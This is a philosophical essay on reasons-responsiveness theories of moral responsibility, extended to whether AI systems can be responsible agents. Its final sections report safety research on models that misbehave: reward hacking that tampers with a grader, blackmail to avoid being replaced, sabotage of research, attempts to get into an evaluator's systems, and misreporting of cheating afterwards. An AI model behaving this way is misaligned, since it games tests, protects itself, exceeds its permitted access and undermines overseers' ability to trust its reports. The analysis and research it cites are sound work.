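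Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a third requirement, which they call receptivity to the actual reason, to regular receptivity and weak reactivity. There must be at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason to do otherwise is present, and the agent recognises that reason. Tony's mechanism meets this requirement when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you, so he is responsible only for slapping Jessica.

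This is the best of the repairs, but a single scenario is again too few. If Tony would see your pain as a reason only when you were wearing a Yankees cap, he would meet the requirement, but it would be no fairer to blame him for slapping you when you weren't wearing one. He needs to recognise your pain as a reason across an intelligible range of scenarios. The requirement also works only if we describe the reason narrowly enough. If the reason not to slap you is that it would hurt *someone*, Tony recognises that reason whenever he spares Jessica.

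### The mirror case for action

In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) describes Milena, who recognises her reasons but can't always act on them. She is calm and thoughtful, and nobody except David can provoke her, however annoying they are. She sees that she has sufficient reason not to abuse him, but she can't help herself, and one day she launches into a vicious tirade.

Fischer and Ravizza's original theory cannot accommodate Milena as Heering describes her. She acts on her reasons when other people annoy her, so her mechanism is weakly reactive. If a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, she must be able to hold her tongue with David too. Todd and Tognazzini point out that the theory makes local deficiencies in reactivity impossible. Fischer and Ravizza could say that David triggers a different mechanism, but they would need better grounds for this than they had in Brown's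 case.

Requiring receptivity to the actual reason does not excuse Milena either, because she recognises the reason. But the argument for that requirement is that it is unfair to blame Tony for ignoring a reason he could not see, and it seems just as unfair to blame Milena for ignoring one she could not act on. A theorist who gives up the claim that an agent who can react to one reason can react to any other should therefore also require reactivity to the actual reason.

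McKenna's test already does this. Milena's reason not to explode is that the tirade would humiliate David, so we keep that reason fixed and vary her other beliefs. She might believe that he has just had bad news, that her sister can hear, or that he is about to leave anyway. If she would explode in nearly all of these scenarios, she was probably unable to act on the reason.

An inability to act can also affect many more situations than those involving one irritating man. Suppose an accountant cannot own up to mistakes. She keeps her promises and would give up a weekend to help a colleague. But whenever their manager blames him for one of her errors, she sees that she ought to speak and shame stops her. The colleague's interests move her readily when helping him takes time or money, so her difficulty is with a particular obstacle, shame, whereas Tony's is with a particular reason. If we sorted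 scenarios only by the reason at stake, we would group the weekends she gives up with her silences and miss the role of shame.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a real example of uneven responsiveness, though researchers disagree about what people with the condition lack. They show little empathy or remorse and often manipulate others, but they may be quite capable of pursuing their own interests. Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, argues that their agency suggests at least two sub-systems of receptivity, and infers that reactivity also divides into at least two. If he is right, a mechanism-based theory must explain how these sub-systems make up the single mechanism that it tests.

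Ramirez adds that Fischer and Ravizza's earlier answers to such worries rely on internalism about reasons, roughly the view that something is a reason for a person only if it connects in the right way with her motivation. They want their theory to stay neutral about the nature of reasons, so they can't easily use this defence.

His inference from receptivity to reactivity is the weaker part of the argument. If a psychopath never recognises a moral reason, we never see whether he could act on one. A person with two systems for recognising reasons and only one for acting on them might behave exactly as he does. Milena and the accountant are better evidence that reactivity can be uneven, because they clearly recognise the reasons they fail to act on.

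Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, also locates the main problem in receptivity. Psychopaths can tell an interviewer that murder is wrong, but they lie a great deal, so he and his collaborators looked for a response that is hard to fake. They gave prisoners a task that measures whether words such as "murder" automatically prime a negative reaction in less than a second. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed the expected effect. The effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them.

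The experiment is good evidence that an automatic reaction is missing, but someone can lack that reaction and still recognise a reason. An experienced surgeon may feel nothing at the sight of a wound and still know how serious it is. It is also unclear whether the reaction is part of receptivity, since it might instead be part of what normally moves people to act on their moral judgments.

Brink and Nelkin are more cautious, suspecting that severe psychopathy impairs responsiveness without eliminating it. They think a lack of empathy may make it difficult or impossible to see that an action is injurious, and they mention research linking psychopathy to abnormalities in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotional learning. Psychopaths have also seemed to do badly on a test that asks people to distinguish moral rules from conventions, though Brink and Nelkin cite later work that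 casts doubt on this. They suspect that severe psychopathy is a better excuse in morality than in criminal law, because a person may be able to recognise what the law forbids without grasping why it is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong would go further and find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or on some similar ground, and then confine and treat them.

According to Baxter (2017), psychopaths are unresponsive to certain kinds of reasons and are not responsible for failing to act on them. This leaves open how to treat cases where several reasons count against the same action. A swindler who empties a widow's bank account may be blind to her distress but well aware that he could go to prison. He can then be responsible for ignoring the risk of prison but not for ignoring her distress.

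This result is odd because the widow does not resent the swindler for being imprudent. Ramirez (2013), in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, argues that even morally blind psychopaths are open to non-moral forms of blame, because their judgments can express hateful or contemptible values. This suggests that the widow could still blame the swindler for his values. But contempt for what he cares about is closer to attributability than to the accountability that Brink and Nelkin want to explain, and it would not justify punishing him.

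### How finely to group the scenarios

Brink and Nelkin's basic definition groups together every situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to act. They acknowledge this may be too crude, and suggest sorting situations by the kind of reason at stake and other features of the agent's circumstances. If fear kept someone from doing her duty, for example, we might look only at situations in which she faced fears or threats of a similar kind or size. An agoraphobe's escape from a burning house would then be weak evidence that she could have gone to a wedding.

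Their account of excuses fits this proposal well, because they think excuses differ in scope and duration. Dehydration can cause a short spell of dementia that affects nearly everything a person does, while a phobia may last a lifetime and affect very little. An excuse that covers only Milena's dealings with David would be unusually narrow, but it would be the same kind of excuse as these.

The proposal matters because an agent can have a good overall record and still fail completely in one kind of case. Suppose Milena has sufficient reason to keep her temper in 1,000 possible scenarios, and David is the one annoying her in ten of them. If she succeeds in 940 of the others but in none of the ten with David, her overall success rate is still 94 per cent. Anyone who counts all the scenarios together will call her responsive and blame her for the tirade.

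A group of scenarios can also be too narrow. The shoplifter who holds back in 60 scenarios out of 100 might do so in only two of the 20 in which his friends are watching. If we count only scenarios in which his friends are watching, the guard is at lunch and the shop has his favourite headphones, he may never hold back. In the extreme case, the group contains only exact copies of the actual situation. If determinism is true, he steals in every one of them, so his ordinary weakness of will would count as an incapacity, as would every other failure to do the right thing.

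Heering thinks that no choice of groups can solve this problem. He describes Razvan, who judges his partner's fidelity sensibly except when he sees his partner smile, head tilted, at another man. Jealousy then blinds him to the evidence. We could excuse him by testing him only in scenarios with a smile and a tilted head. But Heering imagines a second Razvan, whose jealousy appears only if the other man also has a moustache. This second Razvan judges sensibly in most of those scenarios, so we need a narrower group to excuse him, and someone can always invent a narrower blind spot.

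Heering also argues that ordinary ways of describing capacities don't allow such fine distinctions. Someone might be able to sing David Bowie's songs except "Life on Mars", and this is a real gap in her abilities because singing that song is a type of action. But Heering denies that someone who can't sing any of them when a former lover is in the room has a separate ability to sing without him present. This argument is less convincing, because we often describe abilities by their circumstances. A man with night blindness can drive by day but not after dark, although driving is the same type of action at any hour.

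The regress of narrower blind spots is a stronger objection. It shows that no single set of groups, fixed in advance, will suit everyone, but we may still find the right group for a particular person by asking what explains her failure. Something about David explains why Milena's self-control fails, so we test her with David. For the second Razvan, the explanation involves the moustache. The shoplifter's friends also help to explain his theft, but they do so by offering him admiration, which he would rather have than a clear conscience. David offers Milena nothing that she prefers to keeping her temper, and instead makes her unable to do what she has already judged best.

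Drawing groups this way also handles Heering's hardest case for agent-based views. Because of an old trauma, Katharina verbally abuses everyone who annoys her except David, with whom she has a mysterious bond. One day he annoys her, and she considers the reasons for and against abusing him and keeps quiet. She seems to be in control, although she would have failed with almost anyone else. Counting all her scenarios together makes her look incapable. She passes if we imagine her without the trauma, but then we should also imagine Milena without her tendency to lose her temper with David, and Milena would pass too. Testing each woman with David gives the right answer for both.

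Heering concludes that control depends on whether the agent actually exercises a capacity to respond to reasons, not on what happens in other possible scenarios. If we choose groups by what explains the failure, we accept part of this, since the explanation comes first and the scenarios serve as evidence for it. Brink and Nelkin could accept that much, because they leave open whether capacities explain what people would do in other situations or consist in it. But they could not make responsibility depend on exercising the capacity, since they hold people responsible for failing to exercise it.

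The theories differ in which scenarios they count, and the choice changes their verdicts on Tony and Milena.

| View | Scenarios that count | Is Tony responsible for slapping you? | Is Milena responsible for the tirade? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Any with the same mechanism | Yes, if his pattern is understandable | Yes |
| The same, with Todd and Tognazzini's requirement | Any with the same mechanism, including at least one where he recognises the actual reason | No | Yes |
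| McKenna | Those with the actual reason and varied beliefs | No | No |
| Brink and Nelkin, without groups | Any with a sufficient reason | Yes | Yes |
| Brink and Nelkin, with groups | Those with a similar reason and similar pressure | No, if your pain forms its own group | No, if David forms his own group |

Fischer and Ravizza can change their verdict on Milena only by describing her mechanism more narrowly. McKenna warned against this in the 2013 chapter, in a passage that Heering quotes. Complex systems often have parts that shut down or give way to other parts when conditions change, as a computer may suspend a program when its battery is low. If we hold the program fixed and ask how it responds to a low battery, the computer will seem less sensitive than it is. A narrow mechanism can therefore make a capable agent look incapable, just as a narrow group of scenarios can.

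McKenna's own test gives the clearest results here because it starts from the reason the agent actually had. But it still needs a description of that reason, and Tony would pass if the description were "it would hurt someone." Brink and Nelkin's suggestion has the same problem, more obviously. Your pain is similar to Jessica's, and other people may be just as annoying as David, so grouping scenarios by similarity could combine the ones we need to separate.

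Their idea of fair opportunity gives them some guidance. If the point is to decide what we could fairly expect of Milena, the relevant scenarios are those that contain whatever she had to contend with when she acted. The time of the choice therefore matters. Heering stipulates that people like her did not know about their blind spots and are encountering the trigger for the first time, which rules out blaming them for failing to prepare. After a few tirades, Milena would know what David does to her. If she then accepted an invitation to his birthday dinner, we could blame her for accepting, because David would not be in the room when she replied and she could spare him by declining.

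## What counts as the agent in an AI system and whether its training history matters

Milena is the same woman when she accepts the invitation and when she shouts at David, so we know whose capacities to test. This is much less clear with an AI system. Suppose an insurance company builds a sales assistant on a general-purpose language model. In its instructions, the company names the assistant Rosie, gives it a cheerful manner, and tells it to recommend the premium policy. A widower with no dependants asks whether he needs that policy. A cheaper one would suit him better, but Rosie recommends the premium one. To apply an agent-based theory, we have to ask whether the agent could have recognised the widower's interests as a reason to answer differently, and acted on it, but at least four things might be the agent.

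### Four candidates

One candidate is the trained network, a collection of numbers called weights that stay the same from one conversation to the next. If we hold only the weights fixed, the test includes scenarios with different instructions. Without the sales instructions, the same network might well have recommended the cheaper policy, so it could pass easily. But this ignores the part those instructions played in producing the answer, much like pointing to Daniel's good sense on calm days. The network can also produce many characters besides Rosie. Shanahan describes language models as role-playing a distribution of characters rather than a single one. Testing the network would therefore mean judging it by what all these characters would do, not just Rosie.

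We could instead test Rosie, the character, holding Rosie's traits fixed while varying the customers, the facts and even the weights, since the company could move Rosie to a newer model. But this test could be circular. If we count something as Rosie only when it pushes the premium policy, Rosie fails by definition, just as Daniel would if we described his mechanism as reasoning that ends in throwing a violin. Research on the inside of networks may help us avoid this problem. Some researchers have linked traits such as sycophancy to patterns of activity in the network, and we could hold one of these patterns fixed instead of the behaviour we want to test. But as *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out, finding a cause of sycophancy does not tell us where one AI mind ends and another begins.

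A single running conversation is a more popular candidate among philosophers. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation threads, not to abstract models or hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model as it runs on one conversation, whatever machines it uses. The two views differ when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers thinks the same individual continues, because the new model continues from the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin think a new one begins, because the streams of information inside the old model have stopped. They regard their evidence as preliminary.

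This disagreement affects how we judge responsiveness. Suppose one model works out that the cheaper policy is better, and then a second model takes over and recommends the premium policy. On Chalmers's view, a single agent recognised a reason and failed to act on it. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, there were two agents. The first recognised the reason but never got to make a recommendation, and the second made the recommendation but may never have recognised the reason.

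To test a conversation, we keep the weights and the instructions and change some of what the customer says. We can't keep every word fixed, because then only chance could change the answer. The conversation can still count as the same agent after these changes, just as you would still be the same person if a friend had told you something different an hour ago.

The last candidate is the deployed system, which includes the instructions and any tools, saved notes and output filters. Suppose the company has added a filter that would delete any recommendation of the cheaper policy. Rosie recommends the premium one, so the filter does nothing. If the agent is the conversation, the filter is an idle intervener, like Black in Frankfurt's case, and the test leaves it out. If the agent is the deployed system, the filter is part of the agent and stays in every scenario, so the system cannot recommend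 the cheaper policy whatever reasons it has.

| Candidate | What stays fixed | What may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | The weights | The instructions, the character and the customer |
| Character | Its traits and values | The customer, the facts and even the weights |
| Running conversation | The weights, the instructions and most of the conversation so far | The customer's reasons and related facts |
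| Deployed system | The weights, instructions, tools, saved notes and filters | The customers and their circumstances |

For a single answer like Rosie's, the conversation seems the best choice of agent. If Hu is right that a test should hold fixed the states that explain the action, it must hold the sales instructions fixed, and these may not be included if we treat the network or the character as the agent. But some AI systems work for days with tools and saved notes. Much of what explains their actions lies outside any one conversation, so for them the deployed system is a better candidate.

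A conversation might be held responsible even if it is over in minutes. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, point out that someone can be blameworthy for an action even if she ceases to exist straight afterwards and so can't be punished.

### Whether a language model can respond to reasons at all

The choice between these candidates matters little if language models cannot respond to reasons. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that they cannot. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. Keshet denies that the resulting variation between runs amounts to choosing. He thinks a responsible agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading is about the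 temperature only because we interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's outputs. He adds that models fail even compatibilist tests like Fischer and Ravizza's, because statistical correlations govern what models do and they don't recognise reasons as reasons.

That last step needs more argument. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether an agent recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern and can act on them, and a statistical process might produce such a pattern. Individual neurons don't recognise reasons either. List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a correct description of a system's algorithm does not make it wrong to describe the system as an agent. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, which is true when a model learns to predict human text. But when developers train a model with rewards,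 the model commonly samples its own answers, and software adjusts the weights according to how well those answers score.

Keshet has a better argument, based on inconsistency. A model may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one context and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer would certainly want to know about this. But how much it matters depends on what the agent is. If each conversation is a separate agent, a contradiction between two conversations is no more incoherent than a disagreement between two people. The contradiction does count against the agent if the agent is the network, or a character that is supposed to be the same in both conversations.

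List is much more optimistic than Keshet, but about free will, which is less demanding than responsibility. He thinks a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that has beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose between, and controls what it does. A thermostat does not qualify, since we can explain it just as well without mentioning choices. List attributes free will to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute it to a person and not to her brain. This rules out the hardware but doesn't settle which of our four candidates is the agent.

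He also denies that free will is sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack that capacity. Similarly, an AI system might choose skilfully between sales strategies without being able to see the widower's interests as a reason for anything.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could have this moral capacity without feeling anything. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as counting for or against an action, and adjusting one's decisions accordingly. (Semler calls the last ability "regulative control", by which she means something close to reactivity. Fischer uses the term for the power to do otherwise.) None of these abilities seems to require consciousness.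 We can learn from a description that someone is in pain, and take this as a reason to help, without having any particular feeling.

It is useful to separate the first two abilities, which are both parts of receptivity. Semler imagines a man who could get home sooner by taking a path on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice that the injury is morally relevant without counting it as a reason to take another path. A language model that can label a sales pitch as misleading when asked has shown the first ability, but this is much weaker evidence of the second. Semler does not claim that any existing system has all three abilities, and thinks artificial moral agents are still a long way off.

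Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller examine the usual conditions for responsibility and find no barrier to artificial systems in the control condition. An artificial system can detect that someone is drowning from her shouts and movements, much as we do, and can call for help. They say current systems already have the executive abilities to respond appropriately in at least some such cases. McKenna would object that a few successes don't establish a pattern. But nothing prevents a machine from having such a pattern, so their claim about what is possible still holds.

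Most of the knowledge condition seems no harder to meet, because an artificial system can represent an action's consequences, its alternatives and whether it is wrong. The difficulty is that a responsible agent must also be aware that she herself is performing the action. In Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's example, Marta has COVID-19 but doesn't know it. On her way to the cinema, she hears a neighbour shout that Marta is going out with the virus. If she doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she is not responsible for going out with it.

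An AI system could be in the same position. Suppose it reads in a log that agent 4 deleted a customer's records, and judges that this was wrong, but does not register that it is agent 4. If it restored the records and warned the customer only after working out which agent it was, that would be some evidence of a first-person representation. Whether that evidence would be enough depends on what first-person representations are. Some philosophers explain them in terms of conscious experience. Sebastián has proposed explaining them by the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why an AI system could not maintain itself in that way too.

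The system would also have to be right about what it is. If the records disappeared during a conversation that has since ended, an apology for "my mistake" in a new conversation may be for another agent's mistake.

### Whether weak responsiveness is enough

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current reasoning models are "emergent agents". She lists five features of full digital agency: self-preservation, the ability to initiate action, psychological continuity over time, weak responsiveness to reasons, and a stable personality. She thinks current models have self-preservation and weak responsiveness to reasons to some degree, and that future systems with all five features would be capable of free will.

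Citing Fischer and Ravizza, Sekatskaya requires only that there be one possible case in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason. Fischer and Ravizza themselves rejected this standard as too weak for responsibility. It may be enough for agency, since the shoplifter who would hold back only for a reader of *Ham on Rye* meets it and is surely an agent. But Sekatskaya also wants her conditions to support free will, and critics of weak reactivity have a strong reply to that.

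Suppose Rosie would recommend the cheaper policy if the widower said that the cost of the premium one would drive him to suicide. This alone makes Rosie weakly responsive. McKenna would answer that this reason is far stronger than the widower's actual one, like the fire that would drive Fred out of his house. He would keep the actual reason fixed and change other things, such as whether the widower is polite or has already agreed to buy something. Brink and Nelkin would ask whether Rosie regularly acts on customers' interests. Even Fischer and Ravizza would require an intelligible pattern in the reasons Rosie recognises.

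Sekatskaya's evidence is better than her standard. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. She compares this to reviewing a friend's mediocre novel, where you can't be both a completely honest critic and a helpful friend. No fixed rule covers all such cases, so a model that handles many of them well has to weigh the considerations in context. Handling many cases well would be evidence of a pattern, not just of a single success.

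However, she also suggests that a system able to respond to its users' reasons should be able to respond to its own. This doesn't follow. A confidence trickster may understand his victim's hopes and fears perfectly and use them to plan what to say, without treating them as reasons to leave her alone. Likewise, Rosie might track the widower's worries in detail only to sell him the premium policy.

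### Values that somebody else installed

Even if Rosie responds to reasons in an intelligible pattern, developers shaped the values behind that pattern, and the company added instructions. If a hypnotist had given a human salesman the same values, most of us would excuse him.

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement is meant for such cases. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see herself as the source of her behaviour, accept that she is a fair target of attitudes like resentment for it, and hold both views on the basis of appropriate evidence. Children normally come to see themselves in this way as their parents respond to their behaviour. Because ownership depends on this process, two people who are exactly alike today could differ in whether their mechanisms are their own. And because both views must rest on appropriate evidence,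 a manipulator cannot install ownership along with the mechanism.

A model could see itself as a source of action if it tracked the effects of what it did and had the first-person representations that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe. Accepting that it is a fair target of blame is more of a problem, because developers can train a model to call itself either accountable or a mere tool. If they do either without regard to the evidence, the model has not taken responsibility. This seems right for a model trained to call itself accountable, but odd for one trained to call itself a tool, because a developer could then ensure that a model was never responsible, however responsive to reasons it was, by training it to deny responsibility. A human who sincerely rejected all blame would raise the same problem.

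The timing of interference also matters. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, contrasts Fischer's verdicts on two versions of a story by Derk Pereboom, in which a man called Plum kills someone. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum as an adult, and Fischer says the mechanism behind the killing is not Plum's own. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason in an often selfish way. Fischer thinks this mechanism can still be Plum's, because Plum had no earlier values for the scientists to override.

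Whether post-training is more like the first story or the second depends on what the agent is. If the agent is the network, post-training changes something that already exists, but there may be nothing to override if the network can play many characters and has no settled values of its own. If the agent is a conversation or a character, it usually doesn't exist until the developers have finished, so all the training is like programming Plum at birth. The first story would fit better if developers later retrained an established character to give up its values, or if somebody slipped new instructions into a conversation halfway through.

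Sekatskaya also treats later interference as the main threat. She thinks an agent can freely change its own character if the changes fit its existing values, but that developers manipulate it if they overwrite those values without its consent. This is hard to reconcile with what she says about training from human feedback. She describes such training as one source of the moral values a model might come to accept as its own, but also counts it among the interventions that destroy the conditions for free agency. She could say that early training creates an agent and later training interferes with one, but she would then need to say when the agent begins to exist.

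McKenna's position seems similar to Fischer's. He calls a reply to a manipulation case "soft-line" if it denies that the manipulated agent is responsible and "hard-line" if it accepts that she is. In one of Mele's cases, rogue scientists give the easy-going Beth the values of Ann, her hard-working colleague. Gudmunsen reports that McKenna wrote in 2016 that anyone who thinks history is irrelevant must accept the "jarring" claim that Beth can be free and responsible. But Gudmunsen counts him among those who give the hard-line reply to design cases. In Mele's main design case, Diana assembles a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will rationally decide thirty years later to do what she has planned. If this is McKenna's view, he would not excuse an AI system merely because somebody designed it, but he might excuse one whose developers had overwritten values it already had.

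Brink and Nelkin's two conditions, normative competence and situational control, concern the time of the action, not the past. As they stand, they give the same verdict on Ann and Beth if the two women have the same capacities and face the same pressures. Agule's (2017) dissertation, *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, defends this kind of result.

Agule argues that history matters only because it causes people's present capacities and gives us evidence about them. He discusses a murderer who suffered terrible abuse as a child, and argues that the abuse can reduce the man's responsibility only if it damaged his ability to recognise reasons or act on them. By the same reasoning, training that left Rosie unable to act on customers' interests whenever they conflicted with a sale would be an excuse, but the mere fact that developers had wanted a persuasive assistant would not.

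The company's instructions might also count as pressure. A human salesman whose manager tells him to mislead customers or lose his job is under some pressure, though usually not enough to excuse him. On Brink and Nelkin's theory, whether an AI system is under similar pressure would depend on whether it would lose anything comparable by disobeying. If it has nothing to lose, the instructions put little pressure on it.

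Gudmunsen disagrees with the hard-line reply to design and argues that design usually prevents an agent from being responsible. Gudmunsen builds on Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's proposal that the source of an action is whatever has the strongest and most reliable causal connection with it. For most people this is their own decision-making, but for Ernie it is Diana's plan. Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a distracted driver would still be responsible for a crash even if a pothole turned out to be its source. Gudmunsen therefore says that an outside source removes responsibility only if it is another agent's action. This leaves room for some designed agents to be responsible, and Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to create them is to let artificial agents evolve.

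Gudmunsen is mainly interested in whether designed agents can be responsible in general, but the test may have different results for different actions. Rosie recommended the premium policy because the company instructed her to, and would probably have recommended the cheaper one if instructed to do that, so the company is a good candidate for the source of the recommendation. But suppose Rosie also invents a story about a customer who lost his house because he chose the cheaper policy. Nobody asked for the story, and neither the company nor the developers planned it, whereas Diana planned what Ernie would do. The story might depend much more on the widower's hesitation than on the exact wording of the instructions.

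Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give a similar answer to the objection that designers are the real source of what their systems do. They argue that designers don't fully control some artificial systems, and that this modest independence is enough, since human beings are probably not the ultimate source of their actions either. The company could still be to blame for the invented story if it let Rosie talk to customers without checking what Rosie was likely to say.

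## Evidence that AI systems recognise reasons they do not act on

Whether Rosie is responsible for the invented story depends partly on whether Rosie could recognise a reason not to tell it and act on that reason. Rosie is imaginary, but researchers have tested many real language models on tasks where the models could cheat, mislead or do harm. In some tests, a model seems to recognise a reason clearly and ignore it. This may be because models get their grasp of reasons from pretraining and their behaviour from post-training, so a model can understand reasons well and still behave badly. Many AI systems would then be like Milena with David.

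### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, a network starts with random weights and predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. Software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels which passages are true or which characters behave well, but knowing what people treat as a reason for what makes it easier to predict the next line of a novel, a court judgment or an advice column. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet work well as an assistant.

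Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network still predicts tokens, but in example conversations where an assistant replies as the developers want. Training on feedback or reward comes next. Preference training takes two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This can go wrong when the score depends only on the result, because code that passes its tests by tampering with them may earn the same reward as code that solves the problem.

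Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, comes close to the simple explanation when she asks whether a language model fits List and Pettit's definition of an agent. On that definition, an agent has representational states, which depict how things are, and motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be. Dai suggests that a model's representational states include its weights, which encode information from pretraining, and that its motivational states include the user's prompt and any fine-tuning. In her view, this does not make the model responsible, because a system may represent complex moral judgments without having control over whether it acts on them.

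### Whether recognition and behaviour come from different stages

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that models with different pretraining behave differently after the same post-training, so post-training is not the only thing that shapes behaviour. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another also learned from artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and one that would help it to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down.

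Before post-training, the first model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent. The artificial documents described situations like those in the questions, but they also reduced bad choices on questions that the researchers had not used as a basis for any documents. On those questions, before post-training, the first model chose the bad action 40 per cent of the time and the second 6 per cent.

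A defender of the simple explanation could reply that these were multiple-choice questions, so the documents may have taught the second model to recognise which action an AI system ought to choose. This reply has some force, since picking an option on a test is very different from carrying out a plan. But it is weaker against *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied scenarios in which a model works as an agent and can take harmful actions. In one, the model reads a company's emails and could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. The Anthropic researchers further trained a base model on documents about the principles they want their model Claude to follow, and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although these texts resembled pretraining data and were not examples of how to answer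 a user. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. They suggest it then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AI characters in such stories often do. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So pretraining seems to supply some of a model's motivation as well as its knowledge.

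Post-training can also change what a model appears to judge. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes a base model that was neutral about stopping immigration and a post-trained version that supported immigration. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, produced such shifts deliberately in three base models. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and they controlled how many of the training answers came from each side. With every post-training method they used, the models' answers to these questions ended up more one-sided than the training data. The preference also spread, less strongly, to questions outside the data.

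An earlier stage of training could also limit the effect of later stages. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with a strong preference on a second round of example answers, evenly divided between the groups, it became roughly neutral. Preference training on evenly divided data left the original preference nearly unchanged. In some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of opinions could restore neutrality.

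The survey answers do not establish that post-training changed the models' recognition of political reasons, because answering a survey is also behaviour. A model could learn to give a party's answers without any change in the reasons it recognises. The same difficulty affects *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Post-training clearly changed what the models did, but they may have weighed reasons differently or learned a different style of response.

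These studies largely undermine the simple explanation. Pretraining and post-training both affect conduct, and post-training affects at least what a model presents as its judgment. We therefore cannot assume that a misbehaving model learned to recognise reasons correctly in pretraining and acquired its failure to act on them in post-training.

### Cheating that a model disowns afterwards

The best-known example of an AI system that seems to ignore a reason it recognises comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a program that ran as fast as possible. The grader had already computed the correct answer to check the program's output. o3's program found that answer inside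 the grader and returned it. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to time it properly.

After o3 had produced one of its plans to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. The ten answers are more informative as a result, because o3 did not simply say "no" whenever somebody questioned its conduct.

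They are good evidence of receptivity, since receptivity is an ability, but they don't show that o3 used that ability while it was cheating. Suppose a woman tells an entertaining story at dinner that a friend told her in confidence. If her husband asks on the way home whether she should have told it, she may immediately say no. She was able to recognise the reason to keep quiet, but it may not have crossed her mind until he asked.

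Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this chain of thought can provide evidence from the time of the act. With OpenAI's help, METR searched 2,752 earlier queries to o3 and confirmed that the chains of thought its software flagged contained reasoning about exploiting the task. But a model can plan to exploit a grader without judging that it shouldn't. The best evidence on that point comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

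AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some runs, and that GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1 per cent of its runs. One model faced a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

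When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they called the cheating wrong less than half of the time. They often admitted the action but described it as allowed. This could be a failure of receptivity, and AISI thinks some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. But a model that understood the rules could also have misreported what it did. Many chains of thought didn't mention cheating, but we can't infer much from that either. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, decides how much reasoning to write for each action and rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules.

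The wording of a question can change a self-report. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model's confession is therefore some evidence that it can recognise a reason, and a denial is weaker evidence that it can't, but neither shows what happened when the model acted.

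### Whether cheating responds to reasons

To measure reactivity, we need to change the reasons and see whether the conduct changes too. METR did this on a small scale by adding different instructions to one task and running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

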